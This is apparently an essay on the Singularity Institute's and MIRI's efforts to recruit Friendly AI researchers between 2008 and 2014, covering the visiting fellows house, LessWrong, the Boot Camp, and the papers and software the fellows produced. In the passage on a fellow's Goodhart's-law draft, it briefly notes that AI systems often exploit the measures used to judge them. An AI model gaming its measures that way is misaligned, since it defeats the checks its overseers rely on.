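# The Singularity Institute's visiting fellows and MIRI's research workshops as a way of finding Friendly AI researchers, 2008–2014

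## What the Singularity Institute was and whom it wanted to hire

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American non-profit whose declared aim was to ensure that artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than any human would be safe for humanity. It had great trouble finding people who could do the research, and between 2008 and 2014 it tried two ways of finding them. It first housed volunteers, many of them readers of a discussion site called LessWrong, in California for weeks or months. Later it invited small groups, mostly young mathematicians and computer scientists, to research workshops that usually lasted a week. In January 2013, soon after the first of these workshops, the Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

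Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Until 2004 it consisted of Yudkowsky doing early research, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. In November 2002, Yudkowsky appealed for new backers in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (SIAI was the Institute's abbreviation). He wrote that without them he would look for a job that left him some energy for the work, and that he would count this as failure. Eighteen months later, in the Institute's newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*, the new executive director, Tyler Emerson (2004), thanked one donor for $7,000, another for $1,200, and five who gave between $10 and $150 a month. He was also looking for donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky.

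The Institute then grew, but mostly outside research. It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations the following winter, and in May 2006 the Institute held its first Singularity Summit, a public conference on the future of technology, at Stanford University. By MIRI's own account, most of its effort from 2006 until early 2013 went into outreach. Ben Goertzel, who became research director in 2007 and stepped down in 2010, worked there only on OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general AI that had little to do with the Institute's central problem. At the end of 2013, after a year devoted to mathematics, Yudkowsky was the only researcher among MIRI's five full-time employees. The other four handled operations.

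### Friendly AI and the case for a small team

The Institute wanted what it called "Friendly AI", capitalized as a technical term for an AI that keeps goals that are good for humanity as it improves itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the design features a benevolent AI would need and how its psychology might differ from a human's. Most researchers now use the name "alignment" for the problem of designing such an AI.

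Self-improvement makes the problem unusual. The Institute's plans centred on a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite its own code, so that each version could design a better one. Such a program might start with a slightly wrong goal, or lose the right one after several rewrites. By then it could be more capable than its makers, who might get no chance to correct it. On this view, the designers have to know beforehand that the goals are right and will survive every revision.

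In 2004 the Institute still planned to build AI itself, and Emerson announced a coming software project to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to handle problems of every kind. He added that the Institute would not start any potentially catastrophic project until it had proof that the result would be good for all of humanity. The theory therefore had to come before the software, and developing the theory did not require a large staff. According to the newsletter, a tiny charity might attempt to build AGI because a small or medium-sized organisation could do more to advance AI than to advance brain implants, the other main route to greater intelligence that the Institute considered.

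In *The Plan to Singularity*, whose first version dates from January 2000, Yudkowsky proposed building a whole AI industry. After the Institute was founded that July, he cut the plan back to a small, private research team. A year later a correspondent asked why the Institute did not put its project on SourceForge, a website for shared programming, and let ten or twenty part-time volunteers work on it under supervision. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: question for the singularity institute people* that volunteers might help with tools, but he thought that AI itself needed a "very tightly knit team".

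One reason he gave, in a LessWrong discussion in December 2009, was that writing code is easy compared with knowing which code to write. Extra programmers are not much use to a team that hasn't worked that out. He also thought that people such as Goertzel were working on a different problem, because a design for general intelligence need not include anything that keeps its goals good.

A second reason for keeping the team small was safety. In a 2011 LessWrong exchange that began with a challenge about how rigorous the Institute's research was, Carl Shulman, an Institute employee, said that a main purpose of a small team was to assemble people who would actually abandon a line of research if they could not show it was safe. Yudkowsky was also reluctant to publish anything that might help others build an AGI. Shulman planned to influence who joined, what culture they formed and what information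 they saw, which would be far harder with a large staff.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who wrote often on LessWrong, doubted that this was enough. He pointed out that cryptographers keep proving systems secure and then discovering that the proof was wrong, or that their formal definition of "secure" had left something out. He thought Friendliness was harder to define and test than security, and asked how talented a team would have to be before its attempt did more good than harm. Shulman answered, without naming a level, that more talented people are more likely to achieve both good and bad outcomes. He put more weight on motives, institutional culture and the ability to judge evidence fairly.

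I think Dai's question matters for hiring as much as for safety: 

a mathematics medal is evidence of ability, and no evidence at all of caution or good motives. The Institute's June 2012 post *Building toward a Friendly AI team* accordingly put trustworthiness and altruism alongside high capability in its description of the people to attract. The team itself remained a plan. In a conversation of February 2011 with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), the Institute's side described itself as still laying the groundwork, and guessed that the project proper could cost several million dollars a year once the right people were available.

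### The page for would-be programmers

The Institute used something close to a job description in its early recruiting. Around 2002 Yudkowsky wrote a web page, "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", and in April 2003 he told a mailing list that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers". In May 2004 Emerson linked to the page as "Team member requirements". He wanted people with expertise in software engineering and cognitive science, said that two team members were confirmed, including Yudkowsky, and wrote that "we need the very best we can find".

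The page came up again, unfavorably, in December 2009. Anna Salamon, who worked at the Institute, had just invited LessWrong readers to stay there as volunteers in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (Salamon, 2009). She knew of more than one brilliant person who had never made contact for fear of not being good enough. She asked such people to write anyway and let the Institute decide whether to refuse them, because an extra application takes only a few minutes to read and losing a candidate is far worse.

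Yudkowsky had warned over several pages that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, then remarked that the team would probably work in Java, a language commonly used for ordinary business software. To one reader, this sounded like a club for the cool kids. Another had concluded that the Institute could use only donors, programmers of genius and a limited number of lesser programmers. That reader had given up on being useful until other people said otherwise, and applied that same day. A third always thought of Reid Barton, who won four gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but suspected that Yudkowsky had meant to set the bar rather lower.

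Yudkowsky replied that the page applied only to people who wanted to be on the final programming team, not to everyone who might work for the Institute. He agreed that it needed updating and admitted that he had not looked at it in a long while. He also conceded that Salamon and the people around Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, were better at cooperating than he was, and that he could work with a much narrower range of people than they could.

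We can't tell from a comment thread how many candidates the page drove away, because the people complaining had come back and anyone it discouraged for good was not there to comment. The page may also have done some good by deterring overconfident people, since the first critic supposed that Yudkowsky was constantly meeting people who thought they could easily solve Friendly AI. But a forbidding page selects readers by their confidence, which is a poor guide to ability.

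Yudkowsky's response to the Java question reflected a change in whom he wanted to hire. In 2002 he had expected the work to require much more code, but by 2009 he thought the choice of programming language hardly mattered, "because AI is not a coding problem". By 2012 the Institute's leaders were describing the work as mostly mathematics. They said researchers would have to turn philosophical questions about reasoning and decision into precise mathematical problems and then solve them.

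One commenter on the *Call for new SIAI visiting fellows* asked why the Institute was recruiting from a "predominantly amateur talent pool" when it could approach people at Google, Intel, IBM or DARPA, the American military research agency. Yudkowsky answered that those places were not selective enough. He wanted olympiad winners, other kinds of prodigies and older people with outstanding records, all together in a very small group. No profession taught the skills he needed, so he looked for proof of talent and fast learning. Another reader, then doing a doctorate, objected that skill at small, well-posed puzzles does not necessarily carry over to research, where much depends on choosing a fruitful direction. He added that Google wanted much the same people and had far more money.

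Salamon's criteria were much wider. She asked for capable people who aspired to rationality and cared about reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. "Dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" was one of fourteen optional extras, along with management experience, a legal background and skill at web design. So in 2009 the Institute was looking for both a rare mathematician to work on the core problem and a versatile volunteer to do nearly everything else.

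### LessWrong as a recruiting ground

LessWrong, where this argument took place, is a public website on which members post essays and comments and vote on them. Yudkowsky started it in February 2009 with essays he had written for Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had launched in November 2006. The essays, known as the Sequences, deal mainly with errors in human reasoning and how to avoid them, and many touch on AI. Recruitment was part of the idea from early on. In his message of April 2003, Yudkowsky had proposed a book on rationality as a way to reach the programmers he wanted. In its account of its work in 2009, quoted in Timelines, the Institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many visiting fellows had discovered the Institute there.

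The site was attractive as a filter because staff could read months of a person's arguments before meeting them, and by then the person had absorbed the Institute's way of thinking. But it selected for people who enjoy long essays about rationality, a group that only partly overlaps with people who can prove new theorems.

In the 2011 exchange about rigour, Dai observed that years of blogging had apparently not brought the Institute one full-time Friendly AI researcher. Shulman did not dispute this. He said that growing numbers of very talented mathematicians and computer scientists were taking an interest, some of them in doctoral programmes in AI, but that there was not much of a core team or research programme for them to join. If he was right, the Institute had more trouble absorbing people than finding them. He was fairly confident that with abundant funding it could put together a competent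 team from people he already knew, though not one with a large share of the world's best talent, and he noted for comparison that the Manhattan Project had employed 21 past or future Nobel laureates.

Critics had a different explanation. One reader of the 2009 call suggested that good technical papers would attract one-in-a-million researchers far better than a book on rationality, which Yudkowsky was then writing and ranked above papers. The questioner who opened the 2011 exchange said that essentially no academics believed the Institute was doing high-quality research, and that this would hamper any plan to find candidates through professors. Shulman named several academics who valued the work, but granted that they were a minority and that the Institute had no PhDs on its staff. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell published his own doubts about the team in May 2012. MIRI's later experience partly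 supports the critics. When its director spoke in 2013 to the researchers he most wanted, perhaps their most common complaint was that the work was too informal, or too unclear to follow without more effort than they wanted to make.

### The hiring funnel and the cases

The stages of the Institute's hiring funnel were reading, applying, visiting, collaborating and being hired, with fewer people reaching each stage than the one before. The Institute described a similar idea in *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, a 2012 post that proposed sponsoring olympiads and building a "pipeline" in which every interested student would have someone to talk to next.

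According to figures MIRI published, it received 227 serious applications to attend workshops between June and December 2013, and was still processing 47 of them at the end of the year. It judged 60 applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year. MIRI had had little or no previous contact with about half of the 23. Some participants had come by other routes. Of all the year's workshop participants, MIRI expected to hire two. The figures do not include people who read a page such as Yudkowsky's and did not apply.

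Three questions apply to each attempt: who came, what research resulted, and who stayed. A meeting can produce a theorem without producing a recruit, or the reverse. Retention here means the share of participants still working on alignment at a stated later date, including those who study it at a university and never worked for MIRI.

The cases run from the first summer interns to the last of seven research workshops. Their dates and sizes come from Timelines, MIRI and Salamon, and the length of the fellows' stays comes from *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010).

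| Date | Case | Size and length |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2008 | First summer interns | One summer |
| June 2009 to 2011 | Visiting fellows | 15 people in the first summer; later stays of a week to three months |
| March 2010 | Decision theory workshop | Five named participants and about a dozen others for part of the time |
| 11–18 November 2012 | First research workshop | 4 researchers, one week |
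| 3–24 April 2013 | Second research workshop | 12 participants, three weeks |
| 8–14 July 2013 | Third research workshop | 8 participants, one week |
| 7–13 September 2013 | Fourth research workshop | 11 participants, one week |
| November 2013 | Fifth research workshop, in Oxford | 11 participants, one week |
| December 2013 | Sixth research workshop | 13 participants, one week |
| May 2014 | Seventh research workshop | The last of the series |

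## The summer interns and the visiting fellows house, 2008–2011

The Institute's summer 2008 interns left few accounts of their time there. Two mentioned it in December 2009, in the LessWrong discussion of Salamon's call for visiting fellows. One had found the summer fun and very educational, had visited several times the following year, and still used ideas first tried out on people there. The other had been there both summers and agreed wholeheartedly with Salamon that it felt like "learning to think". These two were probably among the happier interns, since anyone who had disliked the place had little reason to comment on a recruitment notice.

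### From a summer group to a standing programme

In early 2009 the Institute was still unsure whether to have a summer group again. That spring Salamon posted *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* on LessWrong, writing that the Institute was "seeing who's out there". The new site had a temporary ban on discussing AI, but she had an exemption because students would soon be settling their summer plans.

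She required applicants to be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk. She also wanted at least one unusual strength and listed eight, starting with brilliance at mathematics or philosophy. The others included a record of academic papers, wide scientific knowledge, the ability to keep a project going without supervision, and skill at writing non-AI software. She later added economics. She mostly wanted older people with "actual past success", but said she would give special consideration to young people who showed promise.

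Most of the projects she had in mind were meant to help understand or explain the risk. Volunteers might improve forecasts of AI progress, write papers that would get academics discussing AI risk, or test ways of teaching rationality. A newcomer could do any of these without working on the mathematics of Friendly AI, which in 2009 was hardly a research programme that someone could join.

Fifteen LessWrong readers moved into a big house in Santa Clara, south of San Francisco, that summer. One of them, Mike Blume, was a doctoral student in particle physics at Santa Barbara. The following year he told a fellow resident, Kaj Sotala, how he had got there, and Sotala published the interview in *Travel diary, days 38-47*, on the blog he wrote as xuenay. A web comic had led Blume to Reddit, where he found Yudkowsky's essays on self-deception. He still called himself a Christian at the time, and the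 essays convinced him that he had been avoiding a conclusion he had already reached. He began posting on LessWrong and became one of its higher-ranked authors.

Salamon then passed through Santa Barbara and held a meetup for readers of the site. The next day she met Blume and argued that, with billions of lives at stake, a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the outcome was worth as much as saving millions of people for certain. He asked the physics office for a leave of absence and moved to Santa Clara for the summer. A year later he was still there and no longer considered himself a doctoral student. A conversation with Salamon could therefore matter more than a written application.

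In December 2009 Salamon made the programme permanent, with people arriving on dates that worked for them and for the programme instead of all together in June. The sample of current projects in her *Call for new SIAI visiting fellows* now began with research on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), anthropic inference (what people can conclude from the fact that they exist to observe anything), and "other non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". It also included planning a popular book, publicizing a forecasting website, making videos about AI risk and improving the LessWrong wiki.

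The qualifier "non-dangerous" affected recruitment. The Institute feared helping others build an AGI, so it had an obvious reason to keep its riskier ideas from volunteers on short visits. If it did, it could watch fellows reason about related puzzles, but less often about the problem it hoped to hire for.

### How people got in

Applicants first emailed Salamon to explain why they were interested, what skills they would bring, and what evidence they had of those skills. A standard CV was enough evidence. They could also suggest projects. Salamon read the emails herself, at least on the first pass in 2009, and then decided whether to ask for anything more. By May 2010, when she posted *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, she asked only for a CV or something similar and a few sentences about the applicant's reasons. She did not set a mathematical problem or ask for a sample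 of technical work in any of these three calls.

In December, Salamon appealed to readers who thought they weren't good enough, writing that such timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it". In May she again told readers not to be intimidated.

She was right that good candidates could be shy. Henrik Jonsson, a software developer from Sweden who came in 2009, had worried most that he would not be talented enough to contribute anything among the Institute's staff and supporters. Another member of the summer group had hesitated for the same reason, but was glad to have gone and had returned as a volunteer by December. Under the May 2010 call, LessWrong readers upvoted people who commented only that they had sent an email, and one of those commenters supposed that the upvotes were meant to encourage others to apply just in case.

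Salamon's recruiting also extended well beyond people who looked like researchers, and it involved giving careers advice as well as selecting fellows. An eighteen-year-old who had dropped out of high school and struggled to follow mathematics asked under the December call which skills to develop. Salamon gave some general advice but told the teenager not to rely on it and to email her instead. She said that anyone else who was serious about existential risk and not yet in touch with the Institute should also email her, because in her experience people chose better ways to help when they discussed their choices with others.

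Mathematics counted for slightly more in the May 2010 call, which listed "a tendency to win math competitions" among the desirable traits. But Salamon offered it as one alternative among several, alongside a background in AI or probability, and listed start-up experience and a talent for building community above it. A reader who had taught mathematics to high school students objected that those who were good at competitions and not much else often attempted only problems they were confident of solving, and adapted badly to unfamiliar kinds. The Institute's central problem was of an unfamiliar kind, and nobody had yet stated it as a mathematical question.

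There is a good case for such a loose process. A written test takes effort to design, deters the people Salamon most wanted to reach, and reveals less about a person than living with them for a month. The visit itself could serve as the test, but only if visitors worked on tasks that would show whether they could do the research, and someone able to judge was watching.

### Terms and cost

Fellows stayed for between a week and three months. The Institute paid for their room and board, and for their flights if they needed help, but the 2009 call offered no other stipend. This was generous for a charity of its size, but it still excluded people. One reader wrote in December 2009 that it would be hard to take a month off work without pay. Another was very interested but wouldn't have a long enough break for another year and a half. Jonsson used his vacation from work to stay for five weeks.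 The terms were better suited to students, unattached people and those ready to leave what they were doing than to the older people with a record of success whom Salamon had hoped for.

By early 2011 Jasen Murray was running the programme. That February, he and others at the Institute described its finances to Karnofsky, who published his notes. The programme cost about $15,000 a month, and the whole Institute spent around $500,000 a year. At that rate, the programme would have cost about $180,000 over a full year, which was more than a third of the Institute's budget and more than twice Yudkowsky's salary of about $80,000.

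The notes contain two incompatible statements about pay. According to the first, all the fellows and Murray received room and board plus $1,500 a month. According to the second, two sentences later, only Murray, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk received the $1,500, and the others got just room and board. De Blanc and Rayhawk were doing research for the Institute at the time. The second statement is more plausible because it fits the terms that Salamon had advertised, and because under the first, ten people's stipends alone would have used up the entire $15,000, with nothing left for rent or food. Murray and a colleague, Amy Willey, sent corrections after the conversation, and Karnofsky added some of them to the notes, so the second statement may be a correction that he inserted without deleting the first.

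The Institute's side also told Karnofsky that the programme had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations", but gave no figures. Many fellows had been reading LessWrong for months before they arrived, and some of them might have donated anyway. The donations were still a real benefit, though a programme could bring them in without finding any researchers. Blume hoped to contribute more by finding a steady job as a software developer and covering food and housing for two or three full-time interns.

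### Life in the house

During his five weeks in 2009, Jonsson worked on the website for the Singularity Summit and on The Uncertain Future, a site where visitors enter their own probabilities for various events and the software calculates what follows from them. He also worked on papers with Shulman and with Nick Tarleton, another member of the group. He read a great deal, played games, took trips to San Francisco and talked about "weird forms of decision theories". When he left, some of the projects were complete and others were still going on.

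Blume helped with an economics paper and enjoyed the mathematical modelling, but decided that others in the house were much more productive at writing papers. He had always liked computers, so he took over technical support. He set up a private copy of LessWrong where the group could discuss its projects, and a network connection for people working elsewhere. When he arrived, the house had one car, a manual that only Salamon could drive, and hardly anyone else had a licence. Blume learned to drive at 24 so that he could help. He told xuenay that the shopping trips were daunting, but that he liked being able to cook a pot of food for ten people. Sometimes nobody did the dishes. There was interesting conversation at all hours, and usually someone around who knew about whatever he wanted to learn.

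Sotala arrived in early April 2010 and wrote diary entries about his stay. Like some of the others, he found it difficult at first that fellows were basically free to do whatever they wanted, but he came to prefer it. While he was there, the house introduced a points system that showed which projects were likely to be most valuable but still let people choose their own. Blume thought it was "pretty nifty" but had not used it. He was spending his days in the sunroom with Rolf Nelson, who was building a website that would show readers the most persuasive reviews for and against popular science books.

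A LessWrong user called komponisto visited for two weeks in 2010. By komponisto's own account, the most visible result was a post and a wiki entry, written among people who considered writing for LessWrong a worthwhile use of time. Komponisto also did rationality exercises, had long conversations and changed some views about AI. Komponisto planned to succeed in a field that was enjoyable in itself and give part of the proceeds to reducing existential risk, rather than become an AI researcher, and expected that being "in the network" would make this easier.

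Another fellow, who spent a month at the Institute in the summer of 2010, later published a question-and-answer account of his stay for his friends. He described the Institute as a "startup think-tank" with little money and few permanent staff. For much of the time, he helped with whatever needed doing. He taught someone to program in C, worked on an application for a government science grant, proofread other people's writing and helped to prepare the Summit. He also drafted a paper on Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. He argued that AI systems would face a version of this problem, especially as they grew more powerful.

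He thought the sourdough bread was the worst part of his month. He left with a new respect for AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent, which he had not previously recognized as a fundamental advance, and a worry about how little anyone knew of what a small nuclear war would do to agriculture.

These people learned a lot and plainly liked one another's company. But the Goodhart draft is the only work in their accounts that was both started by one person alone and about the theory of how AI systems behave. Someone watching Blume could have learned that he was dependable, quick to learn and willing to take on dull jobs, but not much about whether he could prove a theorem, because for most of the year he did nothing that required it.

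Blume agreed with Vassar's comparison of the house to a university. He thought it existed mainly to make people more capable, more rational and more aware of how hard the problem was, rather than to produce theorems. By doing so, it was meant to start a community that would keep looking for solutions nobody had thought of yet. He thought it mostly did this well but should get better at helping people be disciplined and organized.

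### Yudkowsky and the fellows

Another LessWrong user joked that to apply, they would have to stop telling Yudkowsky he was being silly. komponisto replied that Yudkowsky was "uninvolved with the Visiting Fellows program" and had probably not known about the visit. This is one person's impression after two weeks, but it fits how the programme ran, since Salamon chose the fellows and Murray later took charge.

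Yudkowsky did sometimes come to the house. Sotala wrote in his diary that Yudkowsky turned up one Monday looking for help with his book on rationality. Yudkowsky had written quickly when he was posting essays and getting constant comments, but very slowly since, so he wanted to see whether having people watch him write would help. It helped a little. He invited Sotala to his own place that Wednesday, broke his record for words written in a day, and asked him back several more times. Sotala was not sure why Yudkowsky had picked him. They were spending hours together, but they were working on a book for a general audience rather than on Friendly AI research.

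If komponisto was right, the programme had a serious weakness as a way of finding Yudkowsky's future colleagues. Yudkowsky admitted that he could work with a much narrower range of people than Salamon or Vassar could. He might have found it impossible to work with someone who got on well with the whole house, or found a difficult guest ideal, and nobody else could judge that for him. He also had more experience of the central problem than anyone else at the Institute, so he was among the best placed to notice when a visitor had a good idea about it.

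Keeping Yudkowsky away from the visiting fellows made some sense, because his time was scarce and a steady stream of guests could easily have taken it up. Salamon and Murray could get to know people first and introduce the best of them to him later. The Institute also had other ways of bringing researchers together, including a separate meeting on decision theory in March 2010. But the February 2011 conversation with Karnofsky suggests that the Institute did not see the house as the main route to a Friendly AI team. Karnofsky's contacts there said that Yudkowsky would attend a conference on AGI at Google that year, hoping to make the connections he would need to build the team. They described the fellows programme mostly as a way of having interesting people around for a few months.

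### The move to Berkeley and the Boot Camp

The programme left its house on Benton Street in Santa Clara at the end of November 2010. The Institute was planning to move it to a larger, more permanent home in Berkeley but had not yet settled the details. A LessWrong user who hoped to visit while in San Francisco in January asked the site's readers, *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*, and was told that the fellows were in temporary quarters and that Murray could arrange a visit.

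They were still at work that winter. Murray told Karnofsky that they were trying to model friendliness and to formalize updateless decision theory, Dai's proposal that an agent should choose the best overall policy instead of the best act given what it has just learned. They were also looking at ways to enhance human intelligence and at what the apparent absence of aliens implies about humanity's chances of colonizing the stars. This work was closer to the Institute's research than most of what the earlier fellows had described. Murray added that "the current incarnation" of the programme would end in March and a Rationality Boot Camp would follow in June.

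Murray announced the programme to LessWrong readers in March 2011, in *Rationality Boot Camp*. For ten weeks, six days a week, participants would get up, meditate, cook, exercise, attend lectures and practise mental skills together. They would learn to draw, to help them notice details they had previously missed, and make requests they expected people to refuse, to help them lose their fear of rejection. Some would finish the summer at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. Murray promised to try different exercises on different people and track which worked best. He called it the kind of programme universities would run "if they actually wanted to teach you how to think". Vassar had also compared the old house to a university, though the students there had set their own curriculum.

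Selection became more formal. Candidates submitted an application by a fixed date in April and had a Skype interview. They had to have read at least some of the Sequences, and Murray wanted people who had been highly productive and already reasoned well. The Institute again paid for room, board and airfare. It still did not test candidates on mathematics, and the program no longer included any research for which such a test would have been useful.

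Several readers thought ten weeks was far too long. One calculated that a camp keeping the hours of American army basic training would total 660 hours, with more teaching each week than in a whole college course. That reader advised Murray to start with one or two weeks, find out what went wrong, and compare two versions if possible. Another would have been ecstatic to come for a week or two but could not give up a summer's work experience and pay. Others asked whether participants could refuse particular exercises. In April the Institute also announced a one-week version, the *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk*, for people who could not spare the summer. The Institute said that "the old visiting fellows program" had shown such ventures could be fruitful, and that it needed effective people who could train to do research, fund it or exert influence in other ways.

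The Boot Camp began in Berkeley in June with eleven people in a house. One of them described the opening sessions in *The first four days* (2011). The participants meditated for half an hour a day and took a class on non-violent communication, whose strong claims the writer distrusted. For an exercise in being rejected, the writer asked strangers to swap T-shirts and asked for free ice cream in at least three ice cream shops. Luke Muehlhauser, a LessWrong author whom the Institute still called a visiting fellow that August, had the participants practise eye contact by staring at each other for fifteen minutes. Salamon used obscure trivia questions to teach people to revise a guess after hearing other people's reasons.

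The writer noted that the group "didn't keep proper records" of that last game, which was probably a mistake. Murray had promised to collect data on exactly that sort of exercise. The writer expected to enjoy the summer, mainly because of the other people in the house, but was not convinced that the lessons would teach much. Salamon replied in the comments that participants would learn more if they threw themselves into an exercise first and judged it afterwards. But she welcomed criticism, because the Institute was running the camp "mostly to learn how to run such programs".

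## What the visiting fellows produced and where they went

The interns and fellows completed one substantial piece of software, a website called *The Uncertain Future*. It calculated when its users should expect human-level AI, given their beliefs about computers, brains and wars. According to the notes published with its code, seven people did most of the work in the summer of 2008, before the fellows programme existed: Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon, Thomas McCabe, Michael Anissimov, Rolf Nelson, Bryan Bishop and Mike Blume. Blume did not come to Santa Clara until 2009, so he must have contributed later, as Henrik Jonsson did. The site appeared around October 2009, and the Institute announced a test version that December, according to Timelines.

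### How The Uncertain Future worked

In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (2009), Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues complained that people who predicted the future of AI usually told one detailed story. People tend to put too much confidence in a story they can easily picture, and other futurists were telling incompatible stories just as confidently. They wanted users of their software to state how unsure they were about each part of the question and let a computer do the arithmetic.

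The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* describes the questionnaire's four parts. Users first considered whether human-level AI was possible in principle, then how long it would take if nothing unusual happened. They then estimated how a nuclear war or other catastrophe might interrupt the research, and how much methods of boosting human brains might speed it up. They also gave separate estimates of things such as how long Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would last and how much computation it would take to model a brain.

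The user drew a curve for each quantity instead of giving a single number. Most of the curves were log-normal, which suits a quantity that someone could easily overestimate or underestimate by a factor of ten. The developers listed experts' opinions beside each question, so a user who knew nothing about nuclear war, for example, could use an expert's estimate.

The software then combined the curves in a continuous-time Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which ones affect which others. In the continuous-time kind, a quantity can change at any moment, and its chance of changing depends on the current state of the quantities with arrows pointing to it. A war, for example, could make AI less likely to arrive afterward. The developers set the arrows in advance, and the user's curves supplied the numbers. The result was a probability distribution over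 possible dates.

In a simplified example, a user sees an 80% chance that human-level AI is possible, a 60% chance that, if it is, researchers would build it by 2060 under normal conditions, and a 10% chance that a catastrophe would stop them first. If these are independent, the chance of AI by 2060 is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 43%. This is less than half, even though the user thinks each step will probably favour AI by 2060. Rayhawk and colleagues noticed the same effect among real users, many of whom gave their favourite scenario less than half of the total probability.

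None of this makes the original guesses better informed. The developers called the site an early trial with many simplifications, and hoped a later version could use historical data. The site had nothing to do with making an AI friendly, but building it took mathematical skill and tested potential researchers better than most of what people did in the house.

### Papers, posts and the Summit

*SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's study of the Institute's accounts, reproduced the Institute's list of ten papers and talks by its "fellows" in 2009. The Institute used the word loosely, since the list included talks by Yudkowsky and Goertzel. Visiting fellows wrote or co-wrote only four of the ten. McCabe and Nelson co-wrote the paper on The Uncertain Future. Jonsson and Nick Tarleton each wrote a paper on machine ethics with Carl Shulman, and both papers went to a conference on computing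 and philosophy that October.

Peter de Blanc was the only visiting fellow on the list who wrote without a staff co-author. His paper was about expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of an action's possible outcomes. He considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. He proved that, under some further assumptions, this average does not exist for any course of action, so the agent cannot compare its options. De Blanc later worked on how an agent could carry its goals over to a new model of the world. Of everything the fellows wrote, this later work was the closest to the mathematics that Friendly AI needed.

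The fellows' other work is harder to count. komponisto wrote a LessWrong post and a wiki entry, and the fellow who spent a month there in summer 2010 wrote his draft on Goodhart's law. The draft was an early treatment of a subject that alignment researchers now discuss frequently, because AI systems often exploit the measures used to judge them. Fellows also helped run the Singularity Summit. The Institute mentioned their help at the August 2010 Summit, the first to make a surplus, in its advertisement *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*.

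### The papers of the 2010 challenge

In December 2009 the Institute tried to raise money for individual research papers. Five sponsors put up $100,000 to match donations made by the end of February (*Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge*, 2009). Donors could give to the general fund or choose a particular proposal. Once donors had fully funded a proposal, the Institute would publicly commit to doing the work. It expected to pay for some of the other proposals from general funds, but not most of them.

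*SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009), a blog post inviting readers to propose their own topics, reproduced one of the Institute's detailed budgets. A paper on anthropics would cost $5,960: $1,400 for conference fees and travel, and $4,560 for 1.9 months of a skilled researcher's time at $2,400 a month. The Institute normally allowed 1.25 months for a conference paper, but had added half as much again because this one covered so many subjects.

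At $2,400 a month, a year of research would cost $28,800, less than even Salamon's $36,000 salary. The estimate only made sense for people who would live cheaply and could start at once. Visiting fellows might live cheaply, but few stayed long enough. Jonsson's five weeks in 2009 were less than the standard allowance for one paper, and he also had to work on a website.

The challenge reached its target on the last day, as the Institute reported in *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!* (2010). Most donors did not choose a paper. According to the final count in the LessWrong thread *The last days of the singularity challenge*, $78,455 of the $100,000 went to the general fund. One reader there considered funding a study of how many lives a dollar could save, but decided that the Institute could better judge where to put the money. Another gave $500 to a paper on "hard takeoff", a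 very sudden rise in an AI's abilities.

In 2011 a LessWrong reader asked what had become of the papers. A staff member, almost certainly Shulman, answered and mentioned his own work with Anders Sandberg on brain emulation and with Nick Bostrom on what evolution implies about the difficulty of AI. He said that donors had fully funded only two of the papers, then went through the projects, whether funded or not.

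| Project | State in 2011 |
|---|---|
| The coherence of human goals | Paper presented at an AGI conference in 2010 |
| Software minds and economic growth | Paper presented at a philosophy and computing conference in 2010; no journal article yet |
| Containing a superintelligence | Paper accepted by a conference that never took place; authors looking for another venue |
| Collective action problems and AI risk | Submitted as a book chapter |
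| Brain emulation and AGI | Late; presented in talks and submitted to a journal |
| AI risk as a cause for philanthropy | First author never delivered; second had not finished |
| Introductory web pages and a list of common questions | Partly online |

About a year and a half after the Institute had offered the six academic papers to donors, two had come out, both at conferences. The planned chapter was for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a book that Springer did not publish until April 2013. Two older papers were also left without a venue because the journal issue they were written for fell through.

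Shulman blamed "substantial planning fallacy", meaning underestimating how long one's own projects will take. The planners had expected it to be much easier than it was to get skilled people to make progress on the papers, through the visiting fellows programme or otherwise. He also admitted that the Institute's plan for reporting to donors had "failed badly".

This is probably the most useful comment anyone at the Institute made about the fellows as researchers, because it came from someone who had written papers with them and had no reason to exaggerate the problem. It does not mean the fellows lacked ability, since a newcomer to a field needs a supervisor and some months to read, and the budgets had left little money for either.

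Some readers were disappointed. In the discussion under *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a 2011 LessWrong post, one of them wrote that the technical papers promised in the fundraiser did not exist. This was a little unfair, since there were two conference papers and donors had funded few projects. The post itself estimated that one really good paper in a major computer science journal would cost $100,000, roughly the cost of a year of a graduate student's time, including recruitment and management. This was about seventeen times the budget for the anthropics paper. A conference paper is a smaller project, but the Institute had plainly been hoping for cheap research.

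### Karnofsky's doubts and the Institute's answers

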